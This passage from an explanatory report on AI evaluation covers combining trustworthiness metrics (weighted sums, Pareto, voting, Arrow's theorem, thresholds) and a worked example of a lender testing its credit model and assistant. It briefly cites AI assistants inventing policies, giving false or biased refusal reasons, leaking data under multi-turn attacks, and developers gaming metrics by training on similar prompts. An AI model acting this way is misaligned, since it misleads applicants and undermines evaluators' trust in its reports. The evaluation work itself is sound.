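$$\mathcal{M}_1 \le \mathcal{M}_2 \iff s_v(\mathcal{M}_1) \le s_v(\mathcal{M}_2) \text{ for every node } v.$$

This ordering is only partial. If a new version of the lender's assistant invents fewer reasons but leaks more data, neither version ranks lower, and someone has to decide which problem matters more.

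Greenberg and colleagues suggest that trees may also make metrics harder to game. This seems optimistic for a tree that takes a maximum at the top, because the developer of Application C can lower the total only by doing better on the scripted prompts, and the easiest way may be to train on similar ones.

### What public bodies have added since

NIST lists an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* by Jensen, Przybocki and colleagues, dated September 18, 2026, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation so that other organisations can plan their own. The lender would benefit most from copying ARIA's combination of scripted prompts, attackers and ordinary users. The lender should replace ARIA's scenarios with real refusals and decide before the tests which questions count towards which aspect. NIST's *ARIA Design Document* includes a plan to publish anonymised dialogues after each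 series of evaluations, which would let outsiders check the annotators' judgments.

NIST is also working on more conventional tests. It took comments on a draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, until March 31, 2026, and asked reviewers when such benchmarks are more or less useful than other kinds of evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, July 2026) reports on the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas using data that only NIST provides. Because the data are unpublished, models should be less likely to score well from having seen the questions in training. But the evaluation can help a lender only if one of the selected areas resembles the lender's own use.

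In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents, and opened it for comments until December 18. If testers adopt the same names for attacks, "attack success rate" may eventually need less explanation, but they would still have to agree on what counts as success.

Outside the United States, the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first joint guidance from a network of public institutes in nine countries and the European Union. The network formed in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now has "measurement" in its name. When members met in Seoul in July 2026, they were still discussing how to evaluate agents.

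## How can scores on several aspects be combined into one decision?

The measurement trees in NIST's ARIA pilot take the largest of three risk scores, but an evaluator could also average the scores or require a minimum on each. These are all forms of *aggregation*, which means combining several scores into one score, ranking or decision. The choice of method can determine the result. Suppose the lender tests four hypothetical assistants with three metrics:

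- privacy, the percentage of attempts to extract another customer's data that fail,
- truthfulness, the percentage of explanations that match the real reason for a refusal,
- helpfulness, the percentage of harmless requests that the assistant answers.

| | Privacy | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 60 | 94 | 95 | 83.0 |
| Assistant B | 99 | 93 | 78 | 90.0 |
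| Assistant C | 90 | 86 | 88 | 88.0 |
| Assistant D | 88 | 85 | 80 | 84.3 |

B has the highest average. A beats each of the others on two of the three metrics, so it wins a majority vote. If the lender requires at least 85 on every metric, only C qualifies. D can't win under any of these methods, because C is better on every metric.

### Averages and weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each score $x_c$ by a weight $w_c$ and adds the results:

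$$s = \sum_c w_c\, x_c, \qquad \sum_c w_c = 1.$$

A plain average is a weighted sum with equal weights. A weighted sum is simple and accounts for the size of each difference in scores, but the choice of weights can change which model ranks first. The *DecodingTrust* scores that Steinle reprints for models from 2023 show this. Those models are far behind current ones, but the arithmetic is the same for any model.

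| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 47.0 | 41.0 | 80.0 |
| Stereotype bias | 87.0 | 77.0 | 97.6 |
| Robustness to adversarial text | 56.7 | 64.0 | 51.0 |
| Robustness to text unlike the training data | 73.6 | 87.6 | 75.7 |
| Robustness to misleading examples | 81.3 | 77.9 | 55.5 |
| Privacy | 70.1 | 66.1 | 97.4 |
| Machine ethics | 86.4 | 76.6 | 40.6 |
| Fairness | 77.6 | 63.7 | 100.0 |
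| **Total with equal weights** | 72.5 | 69.2 | 74.7 |
| **Total with 0.35 on each of the first two kinds of robustness and 0.05 on the rest** | 68.1 | 73.2 | 67.9 |

With equal weights, GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 by 72.5 to 69.2, and Llama 2 beats both. With the second set of weights, GPT-4 goes from last to first. If the other six aspects share the remaining weight equally, GPT-4 leads as soon as each of the two robustness weights exceeds about 0.24. (Steinle's own totals for the neutral case are 4% higher than these because eight rounded weights of 13% add up to 104%, but the order is the same.)

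Equal weights also favour some aspects over others, depending on how a benchmark divides them. *DecodingTrust* has eight headings, three for robustness and one for privacy, so a plain average gives robustness 37.5% of the total weight and privacy 12.5%. Splitting privacy into three headings instead would make the average favour different models.

The lender should choose weights by considering how many points on one aspect it would give up for a point on another. Weights of 0.35 for robustness and 0.05 for privacy mean that one extra point of robustness makes up for a loss of seven points of privacy. Staff may find it easier to say whether they would accept that trade than whether privacy deserves a weight of 0.05.

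The type of average matters too. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) tested two credit models on 300 German loan records. It measured accuracy, explainability and robustness on scales from 0 to 1 and combined the three scores using four different rules. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Rule | Logistic regression | Random forest |
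|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.631 (0.603 to 0.661) | 0.672 (0.646 to 0.700) |
| Geometric mean | 0.535 (0.492 to 0.567) | 0.601 (0.567 to 0.632) |
| Root mean square | 0.699 (0.678 to 0.725) | 0.721 (0.701 to 0.746) |
| TOPSIS (distance from an ideal and a worst case) | 0.380 (0.357 to 0.406) | 0.415 (0.394 to 0.438) |

The geometric mean multiplies the values and takes a root, so low values pull it down more than they pull down the arithmetic mean. The root mean square gives more weight to high values. The random forest comes first under every rule, but with a pass mark of 0.6, the logistic regression would pass under the arithmetic mean and fail under the geometric mean. In both cases, the whole interval is on one side of the pass mark. A pass mark for a combined score is therefore meaningful only if the formula is specified.

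### Pareto comparison and preference sampling

Pareto comparison needs no weights. One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every aspect and better on at least one. The evaluator discards every dominated model, as the lender can discard assistant D.

This is a safe first step, but it often removes few models. Steinle found that it kept 7 of the 8 models in *DecodingTrust* and, when the lower-level scores were averaged, 11 of the 21 in *TrustLLM*. The more aspects there are, the less often one model beats another on all of them. If two models' results on eight aspects were unrelated, the chance that either would win all eight would be 1 in 128. Even a tiny lead on one aspect also prevents another model from dominating. RedPajama, a small open model, is worse than Llama 2 on six of the eight aspects and equal on fairness, but Llama 2 does not dominate it because it leads by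 three points on misleading examples.

Steinle's alternative, *preference sampling*, looks at many possible weightings:

1. Draw a random set of weights that add up to 1.
2. Calculate each model's weighted sum and note which model wins.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. A model's score is the percentage of draws that it wins.

The user can influence the draws by assigning a number to each aspect. A relatively large number for privacy makes high privacy weights more common, and larger numbers overall make the draws vary less, which suits a user who is confident about the weights. (The draws come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares of a whole.)

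With the number for every aspect set to 1, Llama 2 won 56.3% of the draws on *DecodingTrust*, and GPT-4 won 44.8% on *TrustLLM*. When Steinle raised the number for privacy on *TrustLLM* from 1 to 2, Llama 2 took the lead with 44.0% of the draws, and at 10 it won 99.3%.

These percentages show how much the choice of model depends on the weights, which a single average can't do. They don't show how good a model is, since even a group of poor models has a winner. They also depend on which other models are in the comparison, because a model gets no credit for a close second place. The model Ernie came second of 21 on *TrustLLM* when Steinle averaged the scores, but it got 0.0% with preference sampling.

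Only 5 of the 11 undominated models on *TrustLLM* and 4 of the 7 on *DecodingTrust* won any of up to 100 million draws. Steinle concludes that the others shouldn't count as trustworthy because almost no user would prefer them. That conclusion is too strong, because a model that never wins can still be the only acceptable one for a user who needs a minimum score on every aspect. Suppose three models score 90 and 10, 10 and 90, and 40 and 40 on two aspects. Whatever the weights, one of the first two gets at least 50, while the third always gets 40. The third therefore never wins a draw, although neither of the others dominates it, yet it is the only model that scores at least 30 on both aspects. Preference sampling excludes it by assuming that every user is willing to trade one aspect for another.

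### Majority voting among metrics

A majority vote across metrics ranks model A above model B if A wins on more metrics than B. It uses only the order of the models on each metric, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide how many points of privacy a point of fairness is worth.

The disadvantage is that the vote doesn't account for the size of each difference. Assistant A beats B by one point on truthfulness and 17 on helpfulness, so it wins two votes to one, even though 40% of attempts to steal data succeed against A and only 1% succeed against B.

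The results may also contradict each other. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied the results of 23 language models on the 57 exam subjects in MMLU. The results came from the HELM evaluation, which records speed and the length of answers as well as accuracy. In formal logic, three of the models had these results:

| | Accuracy | Time | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
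| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 seconds | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 seconds | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 seconds | 1.00 byte |

Shorter times and shorter answers count as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. A majority vote across the three metrics therefore produces a cycle, with no overall ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles among human voters in 1785.

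Gordienko and colleagues searched every trio of 22 models with every trio of six metrics, about 30,000 combinations per subject, and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. A search that wide can find a cycle even if cycles are rare. When they fixed the models and metrics in advance, the vote produced a coherent ranking 93.7% of the time, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, it did so 80.8% of the time.

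Averaging each model's ranks across the metrics avoids cycles, but adding a new model can change the order of two existing ones. In world history, Claude 3 Opus was third of 15 models, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Gordienko and colleagues then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude 3 Opus's speed rank by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth overall, behind both Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Adding one model reversed the order of at least one pair of existing models in 44 of the 57 subjects.

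None of the metrics in this study measures fairness, privacy or safety, so the counts apply to trustworthiness only by analogy. Cycles and flips can occur with any metrics that rank models differently, but they may be more or less common with metrics that measure, for example, leaks and biased refusals.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that such problems affect every method of combining rankings. His theorem applies when there are at least two voters and three options. In terms of metrics and models, and following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), no method can meet all five of these conditions:

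- *Unrestricted domain*: the method works for every possible combination of rankings.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every metric ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no single metric always determines the result.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the order of A and B depends only on how the metrics rank those two, and not on how they rank C.

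Majority voting violates social ordering, and averaging ranks violates independence. If the lender picked the assistant with the best privacy, that rule would violate only non-dictatorship. Letting one person decide for everyone is unfair to the others, but ignoring a metric is unfair to no one, so choosing on privacy alone could be reasonable if leaks are far worse than anything else that could go wrong in the setting.

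The most promising condition to relax is unrestricted domain, because metrics don't rank models in every possible way. Gordienko and colleagues examine three patterns that guarantee a coherent majority ranking, the first two only with an odd number of metrics:

- *Single-peaked*: the evaluator can arrange the models in a line so that each metric has one favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side.
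- *Group-separable*: within any set of models, there is a group that every metric places entirely above or entirely below the rest.
- *Near-agreement*: no two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models.

A lender comparing strict, moderate and lenient versions of its assistant might meet the first condition. A metric of harmful replies ranks the strict version first, the moderate one second and the lenient one last. A metric of over-refusal reverses this order. If a third metric, the quality of explanations, ranks the moderate version first and the strict one last, the moderate version beats each of the others on two of the three metrics, so no cycle can occur.

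Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, and in 46.5% of them at least one of the three patterns held in all 57 subjects. But single-peakedness held in all subjects for 99.0% of the combinations that used only accuracy metrics, compared with 33.1% of those that included speed or length. The patterns are therefore most common when the metrics measure nearly the same thing, which is also when choosing is easiest for an evaluator.

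The test most relevant to trustworthiness used six classifiers on 63 datasets, with one accuracy metric and two robustness metrics. At least one pattern held on only 17 datasets, but the majority ranking was coherent on 51. A single classifier beat all the others on 60, since choosing one model is easier than ranking them all. If no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues suggest shortlisting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. The lender could then choose from the shortlist by whichever aspect matters most.

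Another way around the theorem is to use more information than rankings contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the economist Amartya Sen's view that rankings alone are not enough for satisfactory social choices. A weighted sum of scores on fixed scales never produces a cycle, and adding a new model can't change the order of two others. But the evaluator has to decide how much a point on each scale is worth.

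The scales have to be fixed in advance. Teams sometimes rescale each metric so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 100. If the lender did this with its four assistants, A would average 67 and B 63, so A would win instead of B. Rescaling stretches a metric more when the candidates' scores are closer together. Privacy scores are spread widely because A's is low, so B's 39-point lead over A in privacy grows about 2.6 times, to 100 points, while A's one-point lead over B in truthfulness grows 11 times, to 11 points.

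A decision can also be made without a complete ranking. In *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, Rodemann and Blocher (2024) compared three optimisers, which are methods for adjusting a model during training, on eight test problems. When one optimiser was faster and another achieved better results, they left the two unranked. They then calculated which of the eight partial rankings was most typical and which was most unusual, and the most unusual came from a model trained on *War and Peace*. If the lender tested its assistants in eight languages, it could use the same approach to find out whether the ranking in one language, such as Spanish, differed from the others, which an average across languages would hide.

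### A threshold for each aspect

Thresholds prevent a strength from offsetting a serious failure. If the lender requires a privacy score of at least 85, assistant A fails, however good its explanations are. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a trial to real use, with higher minimums for agents that act alone. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable without supervision. The lender could therefore set a lower threshold for an assistant that drafts replies for staff than for one that changes payment dates itself.

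*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) applies a gate like this to each task. A task counts as "trusted" only if:

- regrading confirms that the agent passed,
- the values in its answer have a basis in the evidence,
- nobody has confirmed a serious false claim by the agent,
- the result is stable when the agent repeats the task.

A task counts as failed if nobody can recheck its result. This rule makes sense for any pass/fail gate, because otherwise a supplier could benefit from keeping poor records.

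Thresholds also have weaknesses. With a threshold of 85, scores of 84.9 and 85.1 lead to opposite decisions, while 85.1 and 100 count the same. If every candidate fails or several pass, the lender still has to choose between them. Some sets of thresholds can't be met together, such as those for the fairness metrics that exclude each other.

Chance also becomes a bigger problem as the number of tests grows. Suppose a sound system has a 5% chance of failing each test through bad luck, and the lender runs 20 independent tests. The chance that it fails at least one is

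$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

A lender that insists on 20 passes would therefore reject a sound system 64% of the time. One remedy is to repeat each failed test on new cases and reject the system only if it fails again. A sound system has a 0.25% chance of failing the same test twice, which brings the overall rate of false rejections down to about 5%. But repeating tests also makes a faulty system more likely to pass. If a single test would catch the fault 80% of the time, requiring two failures in a row would catch it only 64% of the time.

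Adding tests doesn't make wrong approvals more likely. Suppose an assistant leaks too much private information, and the privacy test has a 5% chance of missing this. The assistant must pass that test to be approved, so its chance of approval is at most 5%, whether there are 19 other tests or none. A long list of thresholds is more likely to block good systems than to let bad ones through.

The 64% figure is also based on the assumption that the tests' errors are independent, which is unlikely if several metrics use the same test cases. Sokolov and colleagues randomly resampled their 300 loan records 2,000 times, recalculating all three metrics each time. For the logistic regression, errors in explainability and robustness had a correlation of 0.54 when the team tested robustness by adding random noise to the data, but −0.14 when it swapped extreme values. With positive correlations, chance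 failures tend to occur together, so fewer sound systems fail at least one test. Negative correlations usually have the opposite effect. The lender could use the same resampling method to estimate how often its own system would fail by chance alone.

Sokolov and colleagues also propose a third verdict, "undecided", for a system whose confidence interval contains the threshold. A system passes if the whole interval is above the threshold and fails if it is all below. In one of their simulations, a pair of checks on an agent had a combined score of 0.808, with an interval from 0.768 to 0.847. This result passes at a threshold of 0.75 but is undecided at 0.80. For the lender, an undecided result would be a reason to collect more test cases before rejecting an assistant.

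### One score or a profile?

An evaluator can also report a *profile*, which is all the scores side by side. Some researchers think a profile isn't enough. An OECD catalogue, whose entries the OECD does not vet or endorse, includes a set of metrics for sustainability, accuracy, fairness and explainability (SAFE). SAFE's developers argue that no standardised metrics provide an overall assessment of trustworthiness, so they offer a summary score. Ferrario favours reporting a profile of requirements together with a function that turns the profile into one level, because a single signal makes it easier to monitor a system over time.

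Perhaps the best argument for a single score is that people reading a profile still have to weigh the aspects against each other, and they may weigh them differently from one day to the next without explaining how. A published formula applies the same weights every time, and an applicant or regulator can challenge those weights.

However, a single score can hide what it leaves out. Sokolov and colleagues' "compliance score" for credit models combines accuracy, explainability and robustness but omits fairness, although fairness is part of the SAFE name and an obvious concern in lending. A composite can also serve the vendor's interests. In Ferrario's airport example, the vendor justifies the faster system's higher fee with an index of "system operational adequacy" that includes speed. The authorities reply that speed hardly matters when passengers have to queue anyway.

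*Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) argues for profiles because they help evaluators check coverage, find the causes of problems and decide what to improve. Qi and colleagues add that the same model can pose different risks depending on its tools and on who must approve its actions. They recommend separate release conditions for each scenario instead of one global score. The lender might then approve its assistant for explaining refusals but not for closing accounts.

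Several recent composite scores for agents try to keep the convenience of a single number without letting it hide a serious failure. Rabanser and colleagues use an equal average of three parts:

$$\mathcal{R} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(\text{consistency} + \text{predictability} + \text{robustness}).$$

One approach is to average three aspects with equal weight and treat safety as a separate constraint. If safety were a fourth equal part of the average, an agent that caused the most severe kind of harm in 1% of its tasks would lose only 0.0025 from its total score.

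On this score, the 15 models became only slightly more reliable over 24 months of releases. The gains were moderate on customer-service tasks and barely visible on the general assistant tasks in GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of parts is subjective. The Brier score makes up a third of the total because it is the only metric for predictability. Consistent success on repeated attempts at a task makes up only a ninth, because consistency also includes the steps an agent takes and the resources it uses.

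*AgentAudit* (2026) combines ten scores from 0 to 100 into a weighted sum, but caps the total at 30 if security, faithfulness to tool results or the integrity of execution scores 29.9 or less. The default weights still need to be calibrated against evidence, and the cap can make the total change suddenly. For example, with equal weights, an agent with nine scores of 90 and a security score of 30.0 gets a total of 84, but lowering the security score to 29.9 reduces the total to 30.

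A formula in *Willful Disobedience* (2026) avoids the jump:

$$S_{\text{final}} = \min\left(\min_{c \in C} S_c,\; \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right),$$

where $C$ is the set of critical scores. The total is the weighted average unless one of the critical scores is lower, in which case it equals the lowest critical score. Critical scores have a weight of 3, important ones 2 and minor ones 1. Suppose an agent has critical scores of 90 and 40, two important scores of 95 and a minor score of 100. Its weighted average is 79, but its total is 40. The agent's developer can raise the total only by fixing the worst critical problem. The result still depends on which scores somebody has classified as critical, and random error in any one of them can lower the total.

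The lender could also use these methods in sequence, first applying thresholds to the most serious harms, then discarding dominated candidates, and using weights only for the rest. Suppose it requires at least 85 for privacy and truthfulness but only 75 for helpfulness. Assistant A fails, and C dominates D, which leaves B and C. B leads by 9 points on privacy and 7 on truthfulness, while C leads by 10 on helpfulness. B has the higher weighted score whenever helpfulness gets less than about 41% of the total weight. If everyone involved agrees that helpfulness deserves less than that, the lender can choose B without settling how to weigh privacy against truthfulness.

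## What does a complete choice look like for one system?

Suppose the lender offers personal loans of up to $10,000 in the United States. Its classifier decides 100,000 applications a year. Its assistant talks to applicants in English and Spanish and can look up files but not change them. All the numbers about this lender are illustrative, including the severities, thresholds and test results.

### Twelve harms and the evidence for them

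A credit model can misjudge whole groups even if it never receives anyone's race or gender. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited 79,251 personal loans from a US online platform. They did not have the platform's own risk score, so they built one from the same inputs. Their model overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. The platform's yearly returns fit this pattern, at 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. Near the approval cut-off, overestimating an applicant's risk leads to a wrong refusal. Higher accuracy may not help. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites evidence that machine-learning credit models are more accurate on average than traditional scoring but show larger racial disparities.

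A single input can also cause harm. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office alleged that one of Earnest's models used the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often. It also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects and had sent inaccurate refusal notices. The settlement resolved these allegations without a trial.

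A reason for refusal can be true and still be bad advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing but has too many assets and already owns a home. Either fact rules the family out. A language model mentioned only the assets, so a family that spent them down would be refused again because of the home. Across 20 models, 37% of the explanations that fully stated one true reason would have left the person ineligible even after fixing it. The tests used rules for benefits and computer access, not credit. A credit score may let one large improvement make up for several weaknesses, but a lender that also has fixed limits, such as a minimum income, could have the same problem.

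The assistant can also mislead people about costs. In an experiment by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, many people assumed that a loan with a lower annual percentage rate costs less in total. But $5,000 at 10% over five years costs about $1,370 in interest, while the same sum at 12% over two years costs about $650. An assistant that repeated this assumption would steer an applicant to the more expensive loan. The assistant can also cost the company money by inventing policies. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable in 2024 for a discount policy that its chatbot had made up.

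*Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 review by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, cites complaints that chatbots failed to open disputes or kept people in loops with no way to reach a person. Today's assistants understand far more, but a lender can still configure one badly.

Stored conversations are another danger. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes how Sears left 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings unprotected. Some recordings continued after the call and picked up household noise, so the harm could extend to people who never contacted the company.

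The lender's staff rate each harm's severity from 1 to 5. Yu and colleagues point out that such scales often leave it unclear whether the steps are equal, so the staff agree that one case of severity 5 is as bad as five cases of severity 1. They also rate how likely each harm is to become a serious problem within a year, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (almost certain). They multiply the two ratings to get each harm's weight.

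| Harm | Who suffers | Severity | Likelihood | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unjustified input lowers one group's approvals | applicants | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong refusals are more common in one group | applicants | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| A borrower gets a loan they can't repay | applicants, lender | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| The assistant gives a false reason for a refusal | applicants, lender | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| An applicant fixes the stated problem but still can't get a loan | applicants | 3 | 4 | 12 |
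| The assistant misstates a cost or invents a policy | applicants, lender | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| The assistant doesn't pass a dispute to a person | applicants | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| The assistant reveals another customer's data | other customers | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| The assistant insults somebody | applicants | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Losses rise after an economic shift | lender | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| The assistant helps with a scam | third parties | 4 | 1 | 4 |
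| Stored conversations leak | applicants, third parties | 4 | 2 | 8 |

### Coverage before and after

The lender first chose four metrics ad hoc: the classifier's accuracy on past loans, the ratio of the two groups' approval rates, a public toxicity benchmark and a public jailbreak benchmark. Here, a metric covers a harm if it would probably reveal a large increase in that harm.

| Harm | Weight | Metric in the ad hoc set | Metric added later |
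|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified input | 8 | approval ratio | |
| Unequal wrong refusals | 16 | none | gap in wrong refusals |
| Unaffordable loans | 15 | accuracy | |
| False reasons | 16 | none | correct reasons |
| Advice that doesn't work | 12 | none | useful reasons |
| Wrong costs or policies | 12 | none | correct answers |
| Lost disputes | 9 | none | handover rate |
| Leaks in conversation | 8 | none | leak test |
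| Insults | 2 | toxicity benchmark | |
| Losses after a shift | 10 | none | actual against predicted defaults |
| Help with scams | 4 | jailbreak benchmark | |
| Leaks from storage | 8 | none | none |
| **Plain coverage** | | 4 of 12 (33%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| **Weighted coverage** | | 29 of 120 (24%) | 112 of 120 (93%) |

Weighted coverage is the total weight of the covered harms divided by the total weight of all harms. For the ad hoc set, this is

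$$\frac{8 + 15 + 2 + 4}{120} \approx 24\%.$$

It is lower than plain coverage because two of the four metrics deal with the harms that matter least.

Even 24% overstates coverage, because accuracy doesn't distinguish unaffordable loans from wrong refusals. If accuracy doesn't count as covering unaffordable loans, weighted coverage is only 12%. The approval ratio can't substitute for the gap in wrong refusals either, because, as Coots and colleagues note, a low approval rate may simply reflect differences in creditworthiness. The two public benchmarks also leave out most of what a financial regulator would care about. *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a separate benchmark built from Chinese financial regulations, because existing safety filters use general categories of harm and overlook breaches of specific financial rules.

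The lender adds metrics in order of weight. The first two raise weighted coverage from 24% to 51%. The leak test comes last, so a lender that stopped at 85% coverage would never run it. Multiplying severity by likelihood ranks rare harms low, so this lender requires the leak test whatever its weight.

### The seven added metrics

| Metric | Construct | Proxy | Data | Threshold | Person responsible |
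|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in wrong refusals | equal treatment of people who would repay | share of repayers the classifier would refuse, by group | 600 repaid loans per group, including trial loans | at most 5 points | head of credit risk |
| Correct reasons | honest explanations | share that state all the main factors and no others | 300 refusals per language | at least 98% | compliance manager |
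| Useful reasons | a workable route to approval | share where changing only the stated facts can reverse the refusal | the same refusals | at least 95% | product manager |
| Correct answers | truthful information on costs and policies | share that match the contract and written policy | 300 questions per language | at least 98% | head of lending |
| Handover rate | a real chance to object | share of disputes that reach a person within two replies | 300 staged disputes per language | at least 95% | complaints manager |
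| Leak test | confidentiality | successful attempts to get an invented customer's data | 300 conversations per language | none | privacy officer |
| Actual against predicted defaults | sound predictions in changed conditions | actual defaults divided by predicted defaults | loans from a past downturn, then new loans each month | at most 1.25 | chief risk officer |

The lender has the weakest data on the gap in wrong refusals, because repayment records usually cover only accepted applicants, as *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) notes. So it gives small trial loans to a random sample of applicants just below the cut-off. It keeps the loans small because a loan that someone can't repay is one of the harms on the list.

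The lender can use US rules as the standard for its correct-reasons metric. The reasons in a refusal notice must "relate only to those factors actually scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). The lender should also compare the reasons across groups. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small language models 8,373 real mortgage applications twice, once with the original neighbourhood and once with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income. One model refused both versions almost equally often but usually gave more reasons when it refused the version from the minority neighbourhood. The lender's classifier is a different kind of model, but its assistant is a language model and could vary its explanations in the same way.

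The useful-reasons metric follows Arunkumar V's definition. If $x$ is a refused application and $C$ is the set of facts that the explanation cites, the explanation passes when

$$F(y) = 1 \text{ for some } y \text{ that differs from } x \text{ only in } C.$$

The lender can test this by changing the cited facts and running the classifier again. The test allows only changes that a person could make, so an explanation that cites only the applicant's age fails. The metric is still lenient, because an explanation passes if some change would work, even if it doesn't tell the applicant which one. Arunkumar V found that language models asked to judge whether the reasons were correct approved nearly every explanation, so their judgment would not be an adequate substitute for this test. A strong judge did well, though, when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

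Each leak test is a conversation of several turns. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) tested 22 language models on financial tasks and found that average violations rose by 159% in the second round of an attack.

The default ratio, actual defaults divided by predicted defaults, shows changes in overall risk that AUC doesn't measure. In a recession, every applicant's risk can rise while the classifier still ranks them correctly, which leaves its AUC unchanged. If the classifier predicts 100 defaults and 140 occur, the ratio is 1.4 and the lender has to act.

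### How many tests are enough?

If the assistant leaks data in a share $p$ of attempts, the chance of seeing no leak in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If there are no leaks in 300 attempts, a leak rate of up to about 1% is still possible at 95% confidence, by the *rule of three*. If 10,000 people a year tried to extract data, up to about 100 might succeed. One leak in 300 attempts raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

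Each subgroup needs its own 300 conversations. If the lender ran 240 conversations in English and 60 in Spanish without a leak, the upper limit on the leak rate in Spanish would be 5%. Splitting each of the two languages into three age bands makes six subgroups, which need 1,800 conversations in total. Staged conversations make this feasible, because a random sample of real ones would need 15,000 to include about 300 from a subgroup that makes up 2% of users. The attempts must also differ from one another, because 300 rewordings of one trick are closer to one test than to 300.

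A threshold of zero leaks can fail a good system. An assistant with a true leak rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of leaking at least once in 300 attempts. With 1,000 attempts, the lender could allow up to four leaks and still show a rate below 1%, and this assistant would pass more than 99% of the time. The lender would have to choose the larger test in advance, not after a failure, and it should investigate every leak whichever test it uses.

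The rule of three can't be used for wrong refusals, because some are certain to occur. Suppose the classifier would refuse 4% of repayers in group A and 10% in group B. With 600 repaid loans per group, the gap is 6 points with a margin of error of about 3, so the true gap could be above or below a threshold of 5 points. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 5,000 repaid loans per group.

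### One planned check for side effects

Cresswell thinks missing an interaction is the most likely way to cause harm by accident. The lender plans to add a privacy filter that deletes any sentence containing an account number or a sum of money. The filter could also delete reasons, such as "your card balances total $9,200", so the lender runs four tests on the same cases before and after adding it.

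| Out of 300 cases in each test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful leak attempts | 5 | 0 |
| Explanations with correct reasons | 296 | 270 |
| Explanations with useful reasons | 288 | 262 |
| Disputes that reached a person | 290 | 289 |

The filter stops the leaks but pushes both explanation metrics below their thresholds. The lender had decided beforehand not to deploy any privacy measure that did this, so it changes the filter to let through facts from the applicant's own file. It then repeats all four tests, since the exception might let leaks back in.

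### The record of blind spots

The lender writes down what its metrics would miss, along with its assumptions about use, such as that applicants write in English or Spanish. The record has five entries:

- No metric covers leaks from storage or by staff. The OECD's *Community Bank Data Breach Caused by Unauthorized AI Application* (2026) describes an employee who uploaded customers' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers to an unauthorised AI application. The assistant could pass every test while this happened, so the security team has to audit storage and staff access separately.
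- The trial loans reveal nothing about applicants far below the cut-off.
- The lender has to infer race from names and addresses, because US law bars it from collecting this information for personal loans. Coots and colleagues cite research suggesting that such estimates can make racial disparities look much smaller than they are.
- Equal error rates don't show whether refused applicants in each group can qualify later with similar effort, a problem that *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) raises.
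- The handover rate covers only applicants who object, and many may not notice a mistake.

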